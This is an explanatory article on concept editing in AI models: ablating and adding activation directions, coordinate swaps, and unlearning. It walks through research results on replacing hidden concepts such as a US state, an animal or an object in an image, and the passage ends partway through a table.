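# Edits that remove a concept from an AI model without putting another in its place

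## What a concept edit does and how it can end

A concept edit is a change inside a trained AI model to alter one concept, fact or behaviour while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Some researchers make such edits to test a theory about how a model reaches its answers. If an internal pattern really stands for Texas, replacing it with the pattern for California should change the answers predictably. Others want to correct an outdated fact or remove dangerous knowledge. Developers may also face a legal demand, because European data protection law lets people request the deletion of their personal data. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for making language models forget, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) count such laws among the main reasons for the work.

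A concept edit aims to remove one concept, the source concept, and often to replace it with another, the target concept. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An editor weakens the model's internal pattern for Texas and strengthens the one for California, expecting the model to answer "Sacramento" instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this edit worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. But an edit of this kind can also remove "Austin" without producing "Sacramento", so that the model completes the sentence with something else.

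Failures like this are common. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, ran similar swaps on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Wichita, which is Topeka, Kansas. The edit was meant to replace Kansas with New Hampshire, whose capital is Concord, but the edited model answered Oklahoma City, then Tulsa. Across 2,450 pairings of US states, the original capital disappeared from the output in 92.8% of trials, while the intended one appeared in 31.4%. The model gave neither capital in 63.3% of trials.

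### From text to activations and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it scores every token in its vocabulary on how well that token would fit next. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A model turns text into scores through a stack of processing stages called layers. Each layer processes its input using weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every text. A mid-sized model has billions of weights. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular text, so they change from one text to the next.

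At each token position the model keeps one list of numbers, usually several thousand long, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

r_i is the residual stream after layer i. a_i comes from the layer's attention block, which moves information between token positions, and m_i comes from its MLP block, which processes each position by itself. At the bottom of the stack, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token. If the layers in between compute that Dallas is in Texas, that result reaches later layers through this sum, so the residual stream is a convenient place to edit.

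A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In many experiments, a concept corresponds at least roughly to a direction in that space. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept influences what the model does next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, gives one simple way to find such a direction. The researchers record the residual stream just before the model responds to "Tell me about" some concept, do the same for 100 other concepts, and subtract the average of those 100 recordings from the first. The resulting arrow points in the concept's direction.

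An editor who finds a vector associated with a concept still doesn't know which part of it affects the model's answer. The Anthropic researchers split each vector into a small component, built from directions tied to particular words the model might say, and a large remainder. The small component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped one item's component for another's. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An edit can therefore change the answer while leaving most of what identifies the old concept in the activation.

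### Taking a direction out, putting a direction in

The first basic operation is ablation. It deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the source direction:

h' = h − (h·r)r

In this formula h is the activation and r is the source direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·r (multiply the matching entries, then add up) measures how far h extends along r. With real models the lists have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see what happens. Let h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and

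h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

As a check, h'·r = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h' has no component along r. The part of h perpendicular to r is unchanged.

Zero is not always a neutral value, though. If ordinary text leaves the activation at about 0.5 along r, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike those they received in training. For this reason, Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation, which sets the ablated part to its average over a dataset. In the example, this adds 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) back, giving (1.1, −0.2).

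The second operation is addition:

h' = h + a·v

Now v is the target direction and a is a number that the editor chooses. If v = (1, 0) and a = 3, adding a times v to the ablated activation (0.8, −0.6) gives (3.8, −0.6), which has an extent of 3.8 along the target. But its dot product with r is 3.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.8. Ablation had reduced the source to zero, and the addition has brought it back nearly to its original value of 2, because v and r point partly the same way. Texas and California are both US states, so their directions probably overlap somewhat too. The editor could ablate r again after the addition, but that would also remove part of the target. The activation would become (2.72, −2.04), and its extent along v would fall from 3.8 to 2.72. A better way is to solve for the two coordinates together before changing either.

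Many researchers edit single neurons or "features" instead of directions. Features are what a second network has learned to pick out of the activations. The arithmetic is much the same because each neuron or feature writes to the residual stream along its own direction, so multiplying its activation by some factor adds or subtracts along that direction.

An edit must be strong enough to change the model's answer but not so strong that it garbles the sentence. Birardi's standard setting amplified target features by a factor of 20. At that setting, a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma produced "AddTagHelper", a fragment of program code, as the first token. At a factor of 5, the same swap produced the intended answer. When Birardi searched for better settings for the failed swaps, the factors that worked clustered around 2.4 and 6.9.

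### Activations, weights and further training

An activation edit changes the numbers a model computes as it runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the editor stops applying it. A weight edit changes selected weights and stores the result, so it affects every text the model processes from then on. Unlearning by further training also changes the weights, but the training process determines which ones. The developer trains the model again on the material it should forget, with an objective that lowers the probability the model assigns to that material.

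### Four questions to ask of any edit

Whatever the method, four questions about an edit need separate answers: whether the source concept still appears in the output, whether anyone can recover it, whether the target concept appears, and whether everything else is intact.

The outcome of a concept edit can be hard to judge because it can depend on the prompt used to test it. One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A tester who had tried only the author question would have recorded a clean swap, with the source concept gone and the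 target present.

The answers to the four questions define the possible outcomes. The examples in the table are invented. In them, the edit is meant to replace Texas with California, and the prompt is a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The source concept no longer shows in the output, whether or not the model still stores it | "a large city" |
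| Erasure | No test in a stated class can recover the source information | Offered Austin, Boston, Denver and Salem, the model picks at chance, and no rewording or retraining in the agreed set of tests changes that |
| Suppression | Removal without erasure: the output has changed, but someone can bring the information back | "a large city", yet "Austin" when the prompt asks where the Texas legislature meets |
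| Installation | The target concept shows, and the model uses it as it would use a real instance | "Sacramento", and then "the Pacific" when asked which ocean the state borders |
| Substitution | Something specific takes the source's place, whether or not the editor intended it | "Oklahoma City" |
| Corruption | The model's general function has suffered | "capital of of the the", or a wrong answer about the capital of France |

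Several of these labels can apply to one trial. The Wichita trial was a removal, because Topeka disappeared, and also a substitution, because Oklahoma City replaced it. It was not an installation, because Concord did not appear. "Removal without installation" covers this trial and also trials that end in a vague phrase or gibberish.

Unlike the other outcomes, erasure is always relative to a set of tests. A tester might reword the question, train the model briefly on related material, or fit a small classifier to its activations, and an edit that withstands rewording may fail the classifier test. A claim of erasure that names no tests therefore gives very little information. Usage varies, and Ren and colleagues keep the word "removal" for the stronger aim of eliminating the model's internal knowledge, which they contrast with suppression. They point out that the two aims suit different purposes.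 A data protection law may require that the information be gone, whereas a developer who wants to keep harmful knowledge out of a chatbot's answers may need only suppression.

### What fills the gap

A language model cannot leave the next position blank. The formula that turns scores into probabilities, the softmax, gives token i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever an edit does to the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Austin" 80%, "Dallas" 8%, "Houston" 5%, "a" 4% and everything else 3%. An edit that does nothing except push the score of "Austin" far down multiplies every other probability by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. "Dallas" now leads with 40%. The editor did not put it there; it was the runner-up all along.

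When an edit removes the source concept and installs nothing, the model falls back on another answer, called the default. Saying that an edit put "nothing in its place" means that this happened. The default may be vague or meaningless, or it may be a definite wrong answer. In the second case, the result counts as a substitution even though the editor chose no substitute.

Most edits act in earlier layers, where the default is harder to predict than a runner-up because later layers keep computing with what remains after the edit. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features for Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capitals of other states. This is a reasonable result, since the state was gone but the request for a capital remained. When they inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. Arora and colleagues saw much the same with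 ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. By rescaling a single neuron, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the name of the state on a majority of 50 questions about state capitals.

Defaults can also block a target that is still emerging. Each token the model produces becomes part of its input, so a bad first token affects everything after it. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida, Birardi found that the first token was "Beach". "Tallahassee" reached a probability of about 30% three tokens later, after the continuation had already gone off course. Scoring only the first token would miss this late rise, but the target's peak probability alone would not show that the sentence had gone wrong.

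Whether a given default is acceptable depends on what the edit was for. Ren and colleagues' standard for unlearning is that the edited model's outputs should come as close as possible to those of a model trained from the start without the material in question. That retrained model also has defaults. If it is asked about a person who wasn't in its training data, it still produces something, perhaps a guess or an admission of ignorance, and the edited model should do the same. Developers rarely have the retrained model to compare with, since the point of unlearning is to avoid retraining. A swap is easier to score because the editor has chosen the right answer in advance.

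## Swapping one hidden fact for another inside a language model

"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps to complete: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Neither the prompt nor the answer names Texas. If a model goes through both steps, it represents Texas only in its activations, and a researcher can replace it there without changing the prompt.

This assumes that the middle step exists. A model could have learned from its training text to associate Dallas directly with Austin, and then changing Texas would not change the answer. Even if the step exists, later layers may recompute Texas from the word "Dallas", which is still in the prompt. Researchers like these questions anyway, because a program can run thousands of swaps and count the successes.

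### Finding the features that stand for Texas

The swaps between US states described earlier come from the first version of a study. Birardi and Paulo (2026) extended it in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* to three more kinds of question, which ask for the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a picture's painter. In total they ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B.

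To swap Texas for California, the researchers first had to find the features for each state. They started from an attribution graph, a map of what influenced one particular answer. Its nodes are features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using only a few active units at a time. Its edges show how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer. To compute these influences, the method holds the model's attention fixed and treats the rest as linear. Even after dropping the least influential features, the graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182.

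Birardi and Paulo then checked where each feature was most active in a few related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A feature that peaked on "Texas" every time went into a group called "Texas". Others peaked on a small word like "is" just before "Austin" and seemed to promote that answer, so they went into a group called "Say (Austin)". Birardi and Paulo used fixed rules to sort 458 of the Dallas features into eight such groups.

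To make a swap, the program multiplies each source feature's contribution by −2 and each target feature's contribution by 20, then adds the results to the residual stream. The model then writes ten tokens, and the swap counts as a hit if the target answer appears among them. The matching is lenient, so "Mark" as the first token is enough for Mark Zuckerberg.

Birardi and Paulo also ran three controls with random features for every pair. Each random set had the same number of features in the same layers as the labelled set, but the features came from outside all the groups connected with the question.

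| Question asks for | Pairs | Labelled: source gone | Labelled: target appears | Labelled: neither answer | Random: source gone | Random: target appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 2,450 | 92.8% | 31.4% | 63.3% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Author | 90 | 64.4% | 6.7% | 66.2% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Founder | 132 | 64.4% | 23.5% | 44.3% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painter's first name | 90 | 37.8% | 4.4% | 36.3% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

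(One of the author figures must be slightly off, since the trials with neither answer can't outnumber those in which the source disappeared.)

Removing the old answer was much easier than producing the new one. Birardi and Paulo explain this as a difference between coverage and specificity. To suppress "Austin", an edit only has to affect enough of the features the answer depends on, whatever those features mean. To produce "Sacramento", the amplified features must represent that particular answer strongly enough for it to outscore every other word in the vocabulary.

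Their best evidence for the second half comes from a smaller experiment where the target was always Austin. Someone had already picked out 22 features by hand for the Dallas prompt. For each source state, Birardi and Paulo turned down the same features every time and varied only which features they turned up. Turning up the hand-picked features, an average of only four per trial, switched the model's answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states. Turning up the automatic groups worked for 40 states, using about 97 features at a time. Turning up the 100 most influential features in the graph, regardless of meaning, worked for six states, and turning up the top 200 worked for one.

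Two failed swaps still produced answers related to the new concept, but not the intended ones. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote that "Kansas is Hutchinson", which is a Kansas city but not the capital. The features in the Kansas group apparently stood for Kansas places in general. A swap from Windows to Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, should have produced the founder Palmer Luckey, but the edited model's top answer was "Rift", the name of the headset.

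### Why random features remove the answer too

The coverage half of the explanation has a problem. In three of the four domains, ablating random features removed the source more often than ablating labelled ones did. Birardi and Paulo take this as a sign that ablation works regardless of what the features mean, because any large enough set will cover the source's circuit. But they drew the random sets from outside the groups that make up the circuit, so if the labels are accurate, these sets should have covered very little of it.

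Amplification is a likelier cause. The random runs also turned half of their features up by a factor of 20, and that many strong, irrelevant signals could drown out almost any answer. Birardi and Paulo's other measurements fit this explanation. When they amplified labelled features by 200, a single frequent token typically took over the output. They also measured how far each edit shifted the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence). Among 30 state swaps, none with a divergence of 12 or more was a hit. In three of the domains, random edits lowered the scores of both the source and the target, without the target overtaking the source, in 35–39% of pairs, compared with 2–9% for the best labelled features.

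The features they turned down may also have done damage. As Birardi and Paulo describe the procedure, the program adds −2 times a feature's contribution to the existing value. This leaves the feature at −1 times its original strength, so it pushes in the opposite direction, whereas an ordinary ablation would leave it at zero. Separating the two effects would require a run in which random features are only turned down, and Birardi and Paulo report none. Without that run, the 83.4% in the table is probably better read as a measure of how easily a large edit disrupts this model than as evidence about ablation.

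The disappearance of the source answer is almost no evidence that the edit found the right concept. For state capitals, editing labelled features removed the source answer nine percentage points more often than editing random ones, but elsewhere it did so less often. The rate at which edits produce the target answer distinguishes labelled features from random ones.

### Fewer features, more hits

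Birardi and Paulo raised the hit rate considerably by swapping fewer features. Each two-step question has three parts, which for the state questions are the city, the state and the capital. The standard edit swapped features for all three. Leaving out the city features raised the hit rate from 31.5% to 43.6%. For books, swapping only the book and author features gave 66.7%, compared with 5.6% when the character features were swapped too. Birardi and Paulo think the city and character features encode the model's input, while the others encode its upcoming output, so swapping the first kind adds disturbance without doing much to steer the answer.

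When they tried all seven combinations of parts for every pair of states, adjusted the strength where all seven failed, and kept the best result, the hit rate reached 72.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the choice of parts, since the rate was already 69.8% before they adjusted the strength. The 72.8% measures what the features can do with ideal settings. An editor who had to fix the settings in advance would get a rate closer to the 43.6%.

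Selecting the best results after the fact can make luck look like success, so it matters that the random features got similar treatment. With the best of three random sets and an adjusted strength, they scored 0.7%. It is odd that this is lower than the 4.6% in the table, since the best of several attempts can't do worse than the average one. Elsewhere in the paper, Birardi and Paulo give 0.2% for random features before adjustment, which fits better with the 0.7%. On any of these figures, luck explains very little of the 72.8%.

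### Exchanging two coordinates

Multiplying features by 20 is a crude way to install a concept, because the edit may be far stronger than anything the model produces by itself. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a gentler method, which uses a tool called the Jacobian lens and moves only what is already in the activation.

Suppose someone nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activation at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the relation is roughly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

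J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the fixed matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction at layer ℓ for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging the Jacobian over prompts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix this general tendency with effects specific to that prompt.

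Researchers can also use the same directions to read an activation, by listing the tokens that score highest for it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lists for the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To swap spider for ant, the researchers work out how much of each direction the activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If V holds the two directions and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the matrix that solves for both amounts at once), then

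c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ switches the two entries of c. Take the source direction (0.6, 0.8) and the target direction (1, 0) from the earlier example, with an activation of (2, 1.6). This is 2 times the source plus 0.8 times the target. After the exchange it is 0.8 times the source plus 2 times the target, which is (2.48, 0.64). In a real model with thousands of dimensions, everything outside the plane of these two directions stays as it was. Solving for both amounts together also avoids the trouble that arose earlier, when adding the target brought back part of the source.

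When spider was replaced with ant, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap was tested on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The correct answer for the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "ant" might contain a bit of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer itself and would not be evidence of a middle step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits took effect. Swapping the middle step worked about 17% earlier in the stack of layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use "ant" before it computes "6".

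These rates are well above the 31.4% for Gemma, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the method. The Claude models are far more capable, and the Anthropic researchers first confirmed that the middle step was visible in the lens. But their success criterion was stricter, because the answer had to come first, not just appear within ten tokens.

### Deleting, adding and doing both

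A coordinate exchange removes the source and inserts the target at the same time, so it can't show which of the two steps causes the effect. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) separated the two steps in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*.

Gong and colleagues mainly wanted to extend the Jacobian lens to concepts that take more than one token, such as "black hole". The original lens has a direction for "black" but none for the whole phrase. To get one, they ask the model to remember the phrase and then give it an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." They record the activations during that sentence, subtract the part that is the same for every phrase, and average the rest. They call the method Concept Lens.

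For the swaps, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same question about different hidden concepts, so that answering one requires concept C and answering its partner requires D. They edited the activations for the first prompt and checked whether the answer to the second appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They ran 2,400 trials on each of five models. In some trials they only deleted the direction for C, in some they only added the direction for D, and in some they did both. They set the strength of the addition by measuring how much of D was present when the model processed the partner prompt normally.

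The table gives the share of trials in which the partner's answer was in the top ten after the edit, and the share in which the source's answer was still there.

| Model | Partner in: delete only | Partner in: add only | Partner in: both | Source still in: delete only | Source still in: add only | Source still in: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 39.6% | 45.5% | 33.1% | 38.7% | 17.2% |
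| Gemma-3-12B | 3.9% | 40.9% | 48.0% | 31.8% | 26.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.5% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 30.0% | 38.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.8% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 43.2% | 48.7% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.4% | 58.0% | 60.2% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 3.8% |

Deletion by itself almost never brings up the partner's answer, which appears in the top ten in only 4–5% of trials. When Gong and colleagues added a random direction of the same size instead, the partner's answer appeared there in 1.7–4.8% of trials. Deletion therefore does about as well as any edit would, and deleting Texas does not promote California in particular.

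More surprisingly, addition removes the source well. On Llama-3.3-70B, adding D without touching C left the source's answer in the top ten in only 8.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% when C was deleted. Gemma-3-12B shows a smaller difference in the same direction, but on the other three models deletion was somewhat better at displacing the source. Addition probably removes the source because the two concepts compete. If later layers pick up whichever concept is strongest and compute its capital or leg count, a strong enough D will displace C's answer even though C was never deleted.

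Doing both gave the highest rate of clean swaps on every model, from 15.7% on Qwen3.6-27B to 59.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. A clean swap is a trial in which the partner's answer was in the top ten and the source's was not. Deletion raised the rate from 22.2% to 38.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 54.9% to 59.0% on the 70B model.

Subtracting clean swaps from all removals in the same figures gives the rate of removal without installation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the source's answer was gone in 82.8% of trials and 38.2% were clean swaps, so neither answer was in the top ten in the remaining 44.6%. Across models, full replacement left neither answer in the top ten in 37–53% of trials, and deletion alone did so in 56–69%. The deletion rates are close to the 63.3% that Birardi and Paulo found for state capitals with a different kind of edit and a different scoring method.

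Adding a random direction left the source's answer in the top ten in 90–97% of Gong and colleagues' trials, whereas Birardi and Paulo's random features removed the source in most of theirs. Scoring explains some of the difference, because an answer that has slipped to fifth place still counts as present in a top-ten test but may never appear in the text. The size of the edit probably matters more. Birardi and Paulo amplified dozens of features by 20, while Gong and colleagues added a single direction at a strength that the model itself uses. At that strength, whether an edit removes the source depends on which concept it changes.

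Any of these rates may include swaps that failed because the concept to be replaced wasn't in the model. A human reader may need "black hole" as a middle step to answer a prompt, but the model may not, and Gong and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the concept is there.

### Four ways to write the new concept

The edits described so far use one direction for each concept. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) asked whether one is enough. (They are not the Huang and Wang who worked with Gong.) Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text. They showed it a national flag and asked either which country the flag belongs to or what that country's capital is. Like the Dallas prompt, the second question has a hidden step, which here is identifying the country from a picture.

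They compared four ways of editing the activation:

| Edit | What it takes out | What it puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Pair swap | The source's amount along one direction | The target's amount, and vice versa, as in the Anthropic experiments |
| Ablate and inject | Everything along a set of source directions | The plain average of a set of target directions, at a chosen strength |
| Subspace replacement | Everything along both sets of directions | What a run on the target's flag has along those same directions |
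| Full replacement | The whole activation | The whole activation from the run on the target's flag |

Subspace replacement has the form

h′ = (I − P)h_s + P h_t,

where h_s and h_t are the activations for the source flag and the target flag, and P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions.

Huang and Wang chose the directions in two ways. In the first, they collected words for the country, such as "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese name. In the second, they searched the vocabulary for the directions that best reconstruct the difference between this flag's activation and those of other flags. For Canada, this search also found "maple".

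When the model was asked which country a flag belongs to, subspace replacement changed nearly every answer to the target, even with a single direction per country. Answers about the country's capital were harder to change. With a Canadian flag and Australia as the target, the pair swap changed the country to "Australia" but left the capital as "Ottawa". Subspace replacement with 25 searched directions per country changed the capital to "Canberra". Across all the flag pairs, the roughly eight directions from the broadest list of country names redirected fewer than half of the capital answers, while five searched directions redirected nearly all of them.

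So an edit can change the name the model gives a concept without changing what the model infers from that concept. As with the swap from Spanish to French described earlier, asking the model only one question would not have shown this.

Ablate-and-inject failed in a similar way to the feature swaps. As Huang and Wang added searched directions, it suppressed the source answer more than subspace replacement did but produced the target less often. The formula may explain this. With each added direction, the deletion covers more of the activation and removes more of the source, but the injection gives every target direction equal weight, which blurs the target. In the set for Canada, the fragment "bc" would count as much as "Canada", although the search gave it about a quarter of the weight.

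Subspace replacement has an advantage over the other partial edits because it copies the amounts along its directions from a run in which the model saw the target flag. An editor who wants to install a concept usually has no such run, and one who did could just use the other prompt. Huang and Wang kept the capital's name out of the searched directions, but they edited every layer, including late ones where the model has already worked out the capital. Since the directions overlap, some information about the answer may have been copied anyway. The near-perfect rates are therefore best taken as showing how few directions are enough when the amounts along them are right.

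### When replacement works

Whether a swap works seems to depend first on how strongly the source concept was present in a form that the edit can change. The Anthropic researchers tested this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. For example, they swapped France for China and checked whether the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. The right answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated where the activation had contained little of the source concept before the swap.

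This makes sense for a coordinate exchange, because the target receives whatever amount the source had. If the activation in the earlier example is (2, 1) instead of (2, 1.6), it contains 1.25 of each direction, and exchanging them changes nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two possible explanations for the weak results with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the words.

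The target's probability before the edit also matters, because an edit can more easily promote an answer that the model already ranks high. Birardi and Paulo found that some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, hardly ever worked as targets, whichever state they replaced. They suggest that the model gives these states' capitals a low probability even without an edit. Among paintings, swapping the features for both the painter and the first name worked in only one of 90 cases. The target in that case was "Claude", for Monet, which had been the model's third choice before the edit.

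An edit must also be made in the right place. Huang and Wang describe an experiment by Zahedi and colleagues on two-step capital questions, in which the state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt. Swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often, presumably because the model has already used some of that information by the end of the prompt. In Huang and Wang's own tests, editing a few early layers did little, and for capitals, editing a window of nine layers remained clearly more effective than editing a window of three. This would be expected if later layers can work out the country again from the image after a short edit ends.

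Even a successful swap may be incomplete. When Huang and Wang replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the model gave Tunis as the capital and TND as the currency code, but it did not give Tunisia's internet domain or telephone code. When they replaced Denmark with Jamaica and asked for the capital's airport code, the answer changed from "CPH" to "SIN", which is Singapore's code, so the edit may have installed Jamaica for only some questions, or not at all.

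Deletion may be harder in larger models. Huang and Wang tested nine models from three families, replacing the directions for the country with those from a blank grey image. In every family, this spoiled the answer about the capital less often in larger models, which apparently had other ways of reaching it. In the Concept Lens results, deletion likewise left more source answers in place on the larger Llama and Qwen models than on the smaller ones. Addition shows no such pattern. It produced the partner's answer far more often on the larger Llama than on the smaller one, but less than half as often on the larger Qwen as on the smaller one.

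## Removing a truck and inserting a giraffe in a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. An object in the picture affects many token positions at once, so replacing it with another may take more than one direction. In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) tested whether one direction is enough to remove an object from the model's description of a photograph, and whether one is enough to add a new object.

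One of the test photographs shows a truck on a snowy street. Bhattacharjee edited only the model's activations for the area around the truck, not the photograph or the model's weights. When Bhattacharjee deleted a direction for "truck", the model described a snowy residential street and mentioned no truck. When Bhattacharjee added a direction for "giraffe" instead, the model described a red car driving down the road. The model mentioned giraffes only when Bhattacharjee overwrote the same activations with random draws from a stored statistical description of giraffes, and it then described three of them standing on the snowy street.

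### How a picture reaches the language model

Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with three parts. An image encoder called CLIP divides the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. A small network, the projector, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the 576 converted lists along with the user's question. This design comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, whose original projector was a single matrix:

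H = W·Z

Z holds the encoder's output for the patches, W is a matrix learned in training, and H holds the visual tokens that go into the language model. Visual tokens have the same length as word tokens but don't correspond to words. For example, a patch showing a car doesn't turn into the token for "car" (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*).

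Each visual token belongs to a known patch, so an editor can select an object by its position. Bhattacharjee draws a box around the object and changes the activations inside it just before they enter the projector. The truck's box contains 150 of the 576 patches. When an edit replaces activations, it scales each new one to the length of the old one. This prevents the disruption that could occur when features are amplified by a factor of 20, because the new activations are no larger than the old ones.

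### Four measures

The main test uses 150 photographs from COCO, a public collection of labelled pictures. In each photograph, the source object fills 2–30% of the frame, and the unedited model mentions that object in its caption. The target is another object from a list of 73, assigned in rotation whether or not it suits the scene. After the edit, the model writes a new caption, and a program searches that caption for both objects.

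Injection is the share of edited captions that name the target. Removal is the share that no longer name the source. Full replacement is the share that meet both conditions. Retention is the share of the original caption's content words, excluding the source and target, that remain after the edit. In an invented example, "A truck is parked on a snowy street lined with trees" becomes "Three giraffes stand on a snowy street". Of the five content words counted in the first caption, only "snowy" and "street" remain, so retention is 40%.

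Injection is a weaker requirement than installation because the caption only has to mention the target. The program detects these mentions accurately. Two people who read 150 edited captions without knowing how Bhattacharjee had made them agreed with the program on 148.

### What one direction can do

The best single direction comes from a method by Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. They run the object's name through the language model and record the activation t at the last token of the name. To remove the object, they change each visual token k that points at least partly along t:

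k′ = k − α (k·t / |t|²) t

With α = 1 this is ordinary ablation, and a larger α pushes the token past zero in the opposite direction. To insert an object, Bhattacharjee adds t instead. At the best strength, the target appeared in 32.0% of captions. In a separate sweep, doubling the strength lowered the injection rate from 30.7% to 16.7%.

Other single vectors did worse. Overwriting every token in the box with the most typical real activation of the target gave 22.6%, and an arbitrary real activation gave 1.9%. When Bhattacharjee averaged the tokens of a real target object and wrote that average across the box, the target appeared in only 6.7% of captions, but the source disappeared from 44.0%. In at least 37% of these trials, therefore, the edit removed the source without installing the target.

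### Mean and covariance

A repeated average loses the variation between tokens. To see what this means, suppose an object covers four patches and each patch has only two numbers: (1, 1), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 3). The mean is (2, 2). The variance of a number is the average squared distance from its mean, which is 1 for both numbers here. Their covariance measures whether they rise and fall together. For each token, multiply the first number's deviation from its mean by the second number's, then average over the tokens:

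[(−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (1)(1)] / 4 = 1

Shuffling the second numbers among the tokens gives (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The means and variances stay the same, but the covariance is now (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0, so the first and second numbers are no longer correlated.

For tokens with 1,024 numbers, the covariance matrix collects the variance of every number and the covariance of every pair. If the object's tokens are d_1 to d_m and their mean is μ, the matrix is

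C = (1/m) Σ_i (d_i − μ)(d_i − μ)ᵀ

### Imitating a real object

Bhattacharjee took the tokens of a real target object from another photograph and built imitations that keep more and more of their statistics. The crudest one repeats the mean. The next shuffles each of the 1,024 numbers separately among the tokens, as in the example. A third draws entirely new tokens:

x_j = μ + Σ_i c_ij (d_i − μ), with c_ij ~ N(0, 1/m)

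Each new token is the mean plus a random mixture of the real tokens' deviations from it. The weights c_ij are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Because the weights are independent, the cross-terms average out and the new tokens have covariance C, apart from sampling error. In the unshuffled example, weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 give (2.7, 2.7). This token is not one of the object's real tokens, but its two numbers still move together. A last step shifts the new tokens so that their average is exactly μ.

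| What goes into the box | Target named | Rest of caption retained |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, repeated | 6.7% | 53.6% |
| Real numbers, each shuffled separately | 20.0% | 51.3% |
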